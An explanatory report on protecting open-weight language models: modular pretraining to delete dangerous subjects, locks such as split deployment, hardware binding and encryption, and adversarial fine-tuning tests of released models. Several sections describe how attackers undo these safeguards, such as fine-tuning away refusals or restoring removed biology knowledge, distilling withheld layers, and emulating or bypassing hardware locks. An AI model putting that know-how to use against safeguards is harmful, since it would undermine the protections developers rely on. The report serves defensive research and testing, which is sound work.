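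The researchers tested this on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) for biology. For comparison, a narrow filter removed only biology articles, and a wide one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

Shilov and colleagues converted each model's error into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model would reach the same error with 5% of the training computation. A good method therefore produces a high penalty on biology and a low one elsewhere.

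| Subject | Narrow filter | Wide filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the wide filter, but it carried a 5% penalty on general subjects. The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general subjects because their training used the same total computation on fewer subjects.

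Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 50 steps for RMU, 325 for the narrow filter, and 350 each for masking and the wide filter. At 260,000 biology tokens per step, 350 steps use about 92 million tokens, roughly two-thirds of all the biology text in the dataset.

Since such figures depend heavily on the attack, the comparison within the experiment is more informative, and it puts masking level with filtering.

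Part of that result could have come from masking making the model worse in general. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when they were as weak on general subjects as the masked model. Masking still took about as long to undo as the narrow filter. But the masked model's error on biology fell faster at first. The researchers took this as a sign that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

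### Several subjects in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. For an input h, the layer computes

output = shared(h) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(h)

where mᵢ is 1 if the module for subject i is on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads virology, the virology module is on and always learns. The shared weights learn from only a random portion of that text, 30% of batches in the first experiment and half in the larger ones. On general text, the shared weights always learn, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes on as well, so that the model works with or without it.

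They measured performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same error. A ratio of 1 means the performance equals the ordinary model's. The first test used a model with 26 million weights and children's stories on 48 topics, four of them removable. MaxEnt, in the table, is an unlearning method applied after training. The LoRA version starts from a filtered model and adds each removable topic with LoRA.

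| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtered model plus LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models also scored about 0.77 without having seen those topics, so a ratio that high does not mean the removal failed. The ratio stays high because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English.

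In the next, more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, the retained subjects and the removed ones. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt.

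The attacker in this test had only about half a million tokens per subject, though it could go over them up to 200 times. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect that more data or computation would recover some of the ability, even from filtered models. The experiment therefore shows that GRAM and filtering perform similarly under a modest attack, but it doesn't measure how much data or computation an attacker would need to undo either.

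They then repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and fine-tuning recovered less of the removed ability in larger models. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says the protection is relatively more difficult and expensive to bypass at larger scale.

The trend partly reflects the design of the test. The attacker always had the same half million tokens, while the training data grew with the model. Those tokens amounted to over a fifth of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training set, but only about 0.2% in the largest model's. Roland and colleagues also caution that the ratios compare each model with an ordinary one of the same size. In absolute terms, the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

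### Dangerous text that nobody labelled

The best argument for gradient routing over filtering is that it works better when labels are missing. If a filter misses a virology paper, the whole network learns from it, whereas gradient routing may still store much of what the model learns from that paper in the virology weights.

Once labelled texts have made some neurons useful for predicting virology, those neurons also help to predict unlabelled virology. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so training does less to teach the shared weights the subject. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In one demonstration, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal activity, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too.

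Shilov and colleagues measured how much leaks past this mechanism. They trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model with 64 million weights was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leakage of about 0.7%, compared with 100% for a filter that missed the same text. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

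Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from their realistic data and trained models with 400 million weights. GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. There was a small loss on general text, where GRAM's ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. To get this result, they had to shrink the modules and the shared part of the network.

In both tests, labels were missing at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a lecture that never uses the usual technical terms, so the labelled examples may not represent the unlabelled ones. Roland and colleagues leave such errors for future work. The Wikipedia experiment is some evidence that masking can handle them, because its labels came from a real classifier and many articles outside the biology category presumably contain some biology.

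### One version for the public and one for vetted users

A single training run can also produce two models. The developer publishes the model without the module and keeps the complete version for vetted users, such as a biosecurity laboratory. Maiwald and colleagues cite this as an advantage over filtering.

It is hard to make the complete model good at a subject while keeping that subject out of the public version. In Shilov and colleagues' main Wikipedia experiment, the complete model was poor at biology even before they deleted anything, with a compute penalty of 85%. A few dozen neurons per layer and one attention head had to learn nearly all the biology. When they enlarged the removable part and let biology text change some of the shared weights, the penalty fell to 30%. But the public version then kept more biology, with a penalty of 88% after deletion, compared with about 95% for filtering.

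GRAM did better on this point. With the virology module on, the 800-million-weight model was almost as good at virology as an ordinary model (a ratio of about 0.98). One training run produces a model whose four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and virology performance held steady when all four were on. Training used no more computation than an ordinary run, while five separately filtered models would have needed five times as much. To stay within that amount, Roland and colleagues had to cut the training text slightly to offset the extra weights.

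A developer that publishes weights may not need 16 combinations, however. It could publish a filtered model and train a private copy on the missing subject, as Rathi and Radford suggested. In the 800-million-weight experiment, doing this with LoRA worked about as well as GRAM when all the data had labels, and the public model would never have trained on the labelled dangerous text. GRAM's main advantage for an open release is therefore probably that it tolerates missing labels. Roland and colleagues note that their setting favoured LoRA because there was so little sensitive text to learn, so GRAM might also do better than LoRA when there is more.

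Either way, the developer has to protect the private part, because it fits the public model exactly and anyone with a leaked copy could restore the missing ability without fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues showed how easy this is by gradually turning a module up from 0 to 1, which restored the ability to about its normal level without changing general performance.

### Experts trained on separate subjects

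A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. The model usually learns which experts to use, so knowledge of a subject is rarely confined to one expert. DEMix instead assigns each expert to a subject in advance, so the developer can delete the expert for an unwanted subject.

The tests of DEMix against fine-tuning have been small and not very informative. In Roland and colleagues' story experiment, its ratio on removed topics rose only from 0.26 to 0.30 after fine-tuning, but its ratio on general stories was just 0.25, so it had learned little about any topic. DEMix had no large shared part, and each expert had to learn basic English from its own slice of the data. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, deleting the DEMix expert removed the unwanted topic only when every story on that topic was labeled. FlexOlmo, a more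 recent design that gives separate data sources their own experts, doesn't appear to have been tested this way.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) reports a stronger result for a design that combines shared neurons with a pool of removable ones. Each source of text activates its own small, fixed selection from the pool. The shared neurons can also learn about a source, but training on every other source keeps changing them. The source's own neurons face less interference and learn its particular facts first, which leaves the shared neurons little to learn.

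In one experiment, researchers trained a model with a billion weights on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, then turned off the neurons meant to store the books' content and fine-tuned the model on part of the books. It relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them. An ordinary model that had undergone unlearning after training recovered its knowledge of the books within 10 steps of fine-tuning.

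For an open release, the developer would have to delete those neurons, but the experiments only switched them off and used another source's selection instead. Sources share a pool of neurons, so deleting one source's selection also removes some neurons that other sources use. The method was also designed to remove particular books or articles, but a field such as virology is spread over a great many sources.

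### What can remain in the shared weights

Deleting a module can't remove what the shared weights have learned, and these methods often let those weights learn some of the material meant to be removable. Roland and colleagues varied how often the shared weights learned from the removable story topics. When the weights never learned from them, the ratio on removed topics was 0.69, rising to 0.78 after fine-tuning. When they always did, the ratio was 0.89 and rose to 0.97, so fine-tuning recovered almost everything. But this shared learning also improved the version that kept a topic, from 0.88 to 1.04. A developer who wants a strong private version therefore has a reason to weaken the public version's protection.

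Casper and colleagues describe offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as closely intertwined, and the two may be as hard to separate with modules as with a filter. In GRAM's realistic test, the cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, networking and operating systems, while the shared weights were trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but any hacking skill learned from the code would remain in the shared weights.

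Shilov and colleagues also expect their method to be as vulnerable as filtering to an attacker who supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt.

All the models in these experiments were small by current standards. Shilov and colleagues' models were too weak to give meaningful scores on WMDP, and the tests of GRAM measured only how well models predicted text. Roland and colleagues trained only once at each of their two largest model sizes.

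They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models with up to 8 billion weights. When a detector flags an unwanted behaviour, the update goes only to a removable set of added weights, at double strength. This extends routing to later training, but it targets behaviour and doesn't show what would happen to a virology module built during pretraining. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

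## Can keys, special hardware or withheld layers keep control of a released model?

Deleting a module before release, as in GRAM, leaves a complete model that lacks one ability. Locks instead withhold something the whole model needs to run, which in principle protects its refusals as well as its knowledge.

| Design | What the user holds | What the developer keeps | What stops the user from running the model alone | Main cost |
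|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split deployment | Some of the layers | The other layers, on a server | The missing layers | Network delay |
| Hardware locking | Weights altered to suit one kind of chip | The choice of chip | Other chips give slow or useless results | Users need the right chip |
| Protected execution | Encrypted weights and a chip with a sealed area | The decryption key and a list of approved programs | The chip's owner can't read the sealed area | Only some chips have one |
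| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted weights | The key that decrypts the answers | The answers come out encrypted | Extremely slow computation |

### Keeping some layers on a server

Split deployment divides a model's layers between the user's machine and the developer's server. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Mistral 7B with the first two and last two of its 32 layers on a local machine and the other 28 in the cloud. The local machine runs a token through the first two layers, sends the resulting 4,096 numbers to the cloud, and runs the numbers it gets back through the last two layers to produce the next token. In the simplest version, a 500-token answer takes 500 exchanges, so a network delay of 50 milliseconds per exchange adds 25 seconds. Casper and colleagues consider some overhead of this kind unavoidable.

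To run the model without the server, an attacker has to replace the missing layers. One way is distillation, which here means filling the gap with random weights and training the patched model to imitate the original model's answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested this with about 51,000 training examples. The table gives each patched model's average benchmark score as a percentage of the original model's.

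| Layers withheld | Share of weights withheld | Copy of Llama 2 7B | Copy of Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 3.16% | 86.5% | 73.7% |
| First layer | 3.16% | 25.3% | 22.5% |
| All but the first six, with noise added to the answers | 81.3% | 24.4% | 22.4% |
| All | 100% | 25.9% | 22.8% |

Which layer the developer withheld mattered far more than how many. Even the worst copies scored above 20%, because guessing earns some marks on the many multiple-choice benchmarks, but copies made without the first layer scored about zero on arithmetic and programming. The amount withheld does matter when it is very small. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, a copy kept 85% of the original's performance when only a small piece of the first layer was withheld, and 22% when the whole layer was withheld.

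The bottom row also shows how limited this attacker was, since nobody can train a good 7-billion-weight model from scratch on 51,000 examples. Against an attack of that size, withholding one early layer protected the model as well as withholding everything, but it might not against a larger attack.

Huang and colleagues' rule for choosing how much to withhold has the same limitation. They define the difficulty of copying as the model's average error when random weights replace the hidden layers, before any training. The developer then withholds the first *l* layers, using the smallest *l* for which

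difficulty(first *l* layers) ≥ 0.95 × difficulty(all layers)

This rule avoids the need to run a full attack for every option. But it assumes that the attacker's training moves the weights only a little, and in the theory behind the rule, that movement grows with the size of the attacker's dataset. The rule is therefore least reliable for attackers with large datasets, who are the ones a developer should worry about most.

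Casper and colleagues are more pessimistic about split designs. Research on small models has found that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions, and nobody has worked out how the effort required changes with the size of the model or the share withheld.

A developer can also withhold individual weight matrices. *SLIP* (2024) describes keeping the most information-rich matrices from across the network on a secure server and running everything else on the user's device. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) adds formal proofs for protocols of this kind. The aim is for the user's part to give no more help in copying the model than the model's answers already do. That is a strong guarantee about the weights, but it doesn't prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on those answers.

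Split deployment does less to prevent fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues, who wanted customers to be able to adapt the model, found that customers could do so nearly as well without the first layers as with every weight. Training works backward from the output, so a user needs only the hidden layers' ordinary output to adjust all the later layers. A misuser could also train away refusals this way while still connected, and the developer would have to notice this from the traffic and cut the user off. Withholding more layers restricts fine-tuning for everyone. When Huang and colleagues hid five layers instead of one, Llama 2's accuracy after fine-tuning for mathematics fell from 29% to 21%.

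### Tying weights to a chip

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tested two kinds of lock. A soft lock makes the model work badly on the wrong hardware. Some chips have special circuits for sparse networks, in which many weights are zero, so the developer can train the model to work at one level of sparsity and fail at another:

minimise: L(p₁) + λ(ε − L(p₂))²

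L(p) is the model's error when a fraction p of its weights is set to zero. The first term keeps the error low at the authorised level p₁, and the second pushes the error at p₂ toward a high target ε. In tests on small image classifiers, accuracy was often between 75% and 95% at p₁ but near chance at p₂.

Someone without the required chip can emulate it in software. This roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights, a slowdown that a misuser would probably accept. Retraining also removed some of the locks within about five passes through the data, though others held up better.

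A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key derived from the chip itself. One such "fingerprint" is the number of clock cycles a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly. It contains at most 20 bits of information, which gives about a million possible keys. Trying every key on a small test model would take

2.7 seconds × 2²⁰ ≈ 2.8 million seconds

or about 33 days on one ordinary processor, even with the slowest of the three scrambling methods. Larger models would take longer because each guess requires running the model. A fingerprint based on tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's memory has more than 256 bits, and guessing it is hopeless.

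But a misuser who owns an authorised chip has no need to guess. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware, and they state that none of their locks provides security on its own. Excluding those attackers is reasonable for a company worried about stolen files. After a public release, though, the people who might misuse the model can buy the same chip as everyone else, and the lock doesn't stop them from fine-tuning the model on it. The weights also return to their normal form in memory when the model loads, so one capable owner could presumably copy and share them.

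Hardware locks would also create problems for honest users. One of the fingerprints changed with the version of the machine-learning software, and the team warns that driver updates, minor chip revisions and ageing could cause trouble too. Locks may also exclude people who can't afford the approved hardware.

### Sealed areas inside processors

Protected execution tries to keep a model's weights hidden from the owner of the machine that runs it. A processor with a trusted execution environment has a sealed area whose contents the rest of the machine can't read. The user downloads encrypted weights, the chip proves to the developer that it is genuine and is running an approved program, and the developer sends the key into the sealed area. Casper and colleagues describe hardware locking as certifying a model for particular secure hardware, which fits this design better than it fits Clifford's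 fingerprints.

If the whole model runs inside the special hardware, the user can fine-tune it only when the approved program allows it. The program could also filter questions and answers, and the user couldn't remove that filter as they could with an ordinary download. No other design in this section does this without sending the user's data to the developer.

The seal has to hold against someone who owns the machine and has unlimited time. If one owner extracts the weights and shares them, anyone can use the model. Hardware support is also limited. Of ten AI chips that Clifford and colleagues compared in 2024, only Nvidia's H100 and H200 had a trusted execution environment. Developers could reduce the burden by sealing only a few layers, as Huang and colleagues intended for their method. But the user then holds the remaining layers unencrypted, so the risks of imitation and fine-tuning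 return.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. In a toy version, the secret key is 7, and encrypting a number means multiplying it by 7, so 3 becomes 21 and 5 becomes 35. Someone without the key can add these to get 56, and the key holder divides by 7 to get 8, the sum of the original numbers. Real schemes are much harder to break, but the computer must regularly run a slow refresh step called bootstrapping, because it can do only a limited number of multiplications between runs.

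A developer could keep control of a released model by encrypting the weights before publishing them. In the version Casper and colleagues outline, only the developer can encrypt prompts for the model. The user's computer does most of the computation and produces an encrypted answer, which only the developer can decrypt. Users would find it nearly impossible to fine-tune the model on their own, because they couldn't read the weights or see whether a change had helped.

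Casper and colleagues put the practical limit for running encrypted models at tens of millions of weights. *CryptoTensors* (2025) similarly reports that one pass through an encrypted model with about 100 million weights takes several minutes. Recent systems handle far larger models. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the first encrypted processing of a prompt by Llama 3 8B, which took 43 seconds. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt on a single H100 processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) cut this to 94.5 seconds on one H100, and to 21.6 seconds on eight processors of another type.

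Those times cover only reading the prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds to write each token of the answer with the same model, so a 200-token answer takes about five and a half hours.

All four systems also leave the weights unprotected. They encrypt a user's prompt to hide it from the company that runs the model, and that company holds the weights unencrypted. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) notes that encrypting the weights is a separate option and that the choice affects speed. Encrypting them would almost certainly be slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers requires an extra, slow step that isn't needed when one of them is unencrypted.

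Memory may be a bigger obstacle. In the form these calculations require, Llama 3 8B takes up 112 terabytes instead of the usual 16 or so gigabytes. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed this about a hundredfold by exploiting patterns in the unencrypted weights, which encryption would presumably destroy. For private prompts, the limit has risen from tens of millions of weights to 8 billion, but none of these results shows that a developer could release an encrypted model of that size.

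### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered language model, in which users get all the weights but not a small key. The key is a list of neurons and attention heads to swap between layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. The released model works normally but lacks some abilities. Making the swaps unlocks those abilities by reordering the weights, without changing their values.

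The developer has to train both arrangements from the start. During pretraining, the movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, so the public model learns not to rely on them. The developer then trains just those weights on the private material:

minimise: L_private(keyed model) + β · change(public model)

The second term penalises any change in the public model's behaviour. In a test with 400 invented biographies, the keyed model recalled every one and the public model recalled none. The extra pretraining could require as little as 5% more computation, though the public model also needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary one.

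El Feghali and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden facts by fine-tuning the public model on half of the biographies. The model learned those but recalled nothing from the other half. Applying 90% of the key recovered almost nothing.

These results are encouraging, but invented biographies are an easy case for the defender, because learning one person's salary doesn't help anyone work out another's. A skill such as virology is harder to protect. The lock hides what the developer added, but an attacker who finds suitable papers can teach the skill to the public model directly. The largest model tested had only 650 million weights, and there is no cryptographic proof that the method is secure. Training also left detectable traces in the movable weights, which a stronger attack might use to narrow the search for the key.

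The key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up only about 266 kilobytes, so it would be easy to send to vetted users but also easy to leak. If it leaked, the developer couldn't stop it from working on copies people had already downloaded.

### A step before full release

The public version of a tiered model is still open-weight, unlike the four designs in the first table. A developer who advertised one of those four as an open release would be claiming the benefits of openness without providing many of them.

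Casper and colleagues accept this objection and propose the designs as temporary stages. The developer would start with restricted access, watch for unexpected uses, and improve the safeguards or change the release plan before publishing everything. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also recommends considering staged release, with monitoring at each stage.

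An ordinary hosted service already allows much of this, so a more complicated stage has to reveal something extra, the best candidate being how people modify the model. Split deployment could show some of that, and so could a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer using such a service as a stage would leave the fine-tuning data unrestricted, which gives malicious users little reason to disguise what they are doing. Some would still stay away, particularly if the developer has announced a date for the full release. After the full release, the withheld part no longer protects anything, and the model depends on whatever safeguards are in its weights.

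Meanwhile, these controls prevent a good deal of outside research. Researchers can't trace a model's computation through layers they don't have, and they can't repeat an experiment after the developer shuts down the server. By contrast, Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

Privacy suffers most under split deployment. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) finds that the risk of a server reconstructing a user's input from the numbers it receives varies greatly from layer to layer. The Mistral design keeps the table that converts words into numbers on the user's machine so that an outside cloud company can't easily read the traffic, but a developer who trained the model already has that table. Huang and colleagues found that the first layers are the best ones to withhold, but if those layers sit on the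 developer's server, the user has to send the prompt itself. Homomorphic encryption also exposes prompts and answers to the developer if the developer does the encrypting and decrypting.

A hospital that wants to keep its records on site would therefore do better with protected execution or a hardware lock. Both can also work without a constant connection. Clifford and colleagues note that locks could allow offline use of some models that companies now offer only through their servers.

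## What does a robust test of an open-weight model involve?

A developer who underestimates what people can do with a modified model can't correct the mistake after release. Yet safety testers usually send prompts only to the unmodified model.

### Why prompts alone give only a lower bound

Let h(θ, p) be how harmful the answer is when a model with weights θ receives the prompt p. Let θ′ stand for any weights that a misuser could produce from θ, including θ itself. Then

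max h(θ, p) over tested prompts ≤ max h(θ, p) over all prompts ≤ max h(θ′, p) over all prompts and all θ′

Testers who only send prompts learn the number on the left. For an open-weight model, the number that matters is on the right.

Trying more prompts narrows the first gap very slowly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe. More prompts cannot close the second gap, because prompting doesn't change the weights. Testers who modify the weights also get a lower bound, but it is a bound on what the model can do after someone has modified it.

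### How much prompt tests miss

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues measured the second gap on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress the biology knowledge that WMDP covers, and saved eight versions from each method at different points in training. The 65th was a TAR model published by its designers. They tested each version against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering: three kinds of fine-tuning (one on harmless text), pruning, and two attacks that disturb the model's internal activity.

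The table shows biology accuracy for the best version from each of five of the methods. Guessing scores 25%. ELM trains a model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject.

| Method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
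| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A model treated with circuit breaking seemed close to guessing when tested only with prompts, but tampering restored about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy. A single fine-tuning step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The TAR model resisted tampering best, but it had lost much of its fluency and scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

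Tampering also took the testers little compute. The longest prompt searches ran the model up to 25,600 times, whereas Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer. However, their list of settings includes some with 25 and 50 steps.

The study also tested whether tampering can warn testers about prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet, which would make it useful for closed models too. The reasoning comes from engineering, where testers load a structure beyond what it will carry in use. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning raised biology accuracy at least as much as the best prompt attack did. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a prompt attack that it had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts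 can achieve, but the estimate was too low for five models.

Results under tampering also helped predict how well prompt attacks would work on each model. In one comparison with four predictors, replacing some prompt results with tampering results raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain was modest and depended on keeping the same test questions. Tampering results on WMDP did little to help predict scores on a different biology test from the Institute.

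All 65 models came from one Llama model, so other models may behave differently. Che and colleagues ran similar tests on nine more versions of that Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. All eight were vulnerable to tampering, but nine models are too few to establish a reliable correlation.

### Searching for the best attack on each model

Che's group used a few fixed settings for each kind of fine-tuning. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the settings that worked best against each model. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which defence designers had already added their defences.

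The nine threats were six kinds of fine-tuning on harmful material, two kinds on harmless material, and one attack on the model's internal activity. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, using earlier results to choose each new one. An automated grader called StrongREJECT scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer.

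Hossain and colleagues reported the highest score among the attempts that left a model with at least 90% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They set this limit because a badly damaged model can agree to every request without giving useful help. Without the limit, the highest-scoring fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

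All 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. Base models in the table are those that have had only pretraining.

| Model | Average over malicious attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended models with 7–8 billion weights | 0.82–0.85 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B, after later training | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.85 | 0.87 |

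Later training made the Qwen3 models slightly more resistant than their base versions, but it made the Llama models less resistant. After tampering, the base and later versions of Llama with 8 billion weights refused about equally often, but the later version gave more useful answers to harmful requests.

A model can also score low because it is less capable. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and the far larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. They refused at similar rates, but the smaller model's answers were vaguer. In a smaller trial, one kind of fine-tuning reached 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.83 on the 8-billion-weight version.

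The defences gave little protection. CRL, which trains a model to represent all harmful prompts similarly so that it can't give detailed answers, made almost no difference under malicious attack. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but the TAR model answered only 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven left the average score within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Their version of TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The remaining two defences severely damaged the Llama models' general ability, and the average score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

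### How a single setting can mislead

Suppose a developer adds a defence to a model, then attacks the original and the defended version with the same six combinations of settings. The original keeps at least 90% of its general ability in all six attacks. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Learning rate | Steps | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, defended | General ability the defended model keeps |
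|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 99% |
| Low | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 98% |
| Medium | 100 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 97% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 94% |
| High | 100 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 91% |
| High | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 40% |

A misuser can try all six settings and keep the most harmful copy that still works. With the defence, that copy has a harmfulness of 0.78, compared with 0.84 without it, so the defence has achieved very little. The 0.90 in the last row doesn't count, because that copy has lost most of its ability. The defence seems much more effective if the developer tests only the medium learning rate for 100 steps, where harmfulness falls from 0.82 to 0.10, or averages all six settings, where it falls from 0.80 to 0.36.

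Booster is a defence that trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. Hossain and colleagues tuned it against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. This lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but under the full-strength version of the attack, the score was at least 0.82.

How many settings should testers try? If a fraction q of them would defeat the defence and testers draw n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

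1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of the settings work, one random attempt has a 5% chance of finding one that does, and 40 attempts have an 87% chance. If all 40 fail, the testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 7% of the settings would work. They would need about 300 attempts, all failures, to bring that figure below 1%. A guided search should do better than random draws, but the results of either apply only to the range of settings it covers.

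Searching can also exaggerate a danger slightly. Every score depends partly on chance, and the highest of 40 is likely to have benefited from it. TamperBench reports the same score that its search was set up to maximize, so its figures may be a little high. Testers can fix this by rerunning the highest-scoring settings on questions that weren't used in the search.

### A test protocol, step by step

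No standard procedure exists yet. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. A full test combining current recommendations could run as follows.

1. State the misuser's resources. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes specifying six things: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares writing this profile before the test to filing an analysis plan before a trial in medicine or economics. Published safety policies are often vaguer. Of the twelve developers whose policies Zhang surveyed, Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no misuser at all, and others used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. The AI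 company Magic was more exact about the attack on infrastructure that worried it, and described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. From a description like that, testers can work out how much computing and how many attempts to allow themselves.

2. Choose comparison models. Marginal risk depends on what the misuser could use instead, so testers need the best existing open models, the leading closed ones and ordinary web search. They should modify the existing open models in the same ways as the new one, because a misuser could do that too. To measure what a safeguard contributes, they also need a twin of the model without it. The researchers who fine-tuned Evo 2 had no such twin and couldn't tell how much ability its data filter had removed. Tse and colleagues would scale the effort to the comparison, with the most intensive testing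 and an outside audit for a model that exceeds the closed frontier and a simpler evaluation for one well below it.

3. Test the unmodified model. The result is the starting point for measuring what Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the safety gap, the extra dangerous capability that appears once the safeguards are gone. They estimate dangerous capability by multiplying accuracy on a proxy benchmark by the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A model with 70% accuracy that answers 5% of such requests scores 0.035. If tampering raises the share to 90% and leaves accuracy alone, the score becomes 0.63. In their tests on Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights, the gap grew with model size.

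4. Modify the model in several ways, with tuned settings for each. The list should include fine-tuning that removes refusals, fine-tuning that restores or adds knowledge, changes to internal activity, pruning, merging with other models, and quantization (storing the weights with less precision). Testers should repeat each promising attack several times, since Qi and colleagues broke published defences partly by reshuffling the training examples.

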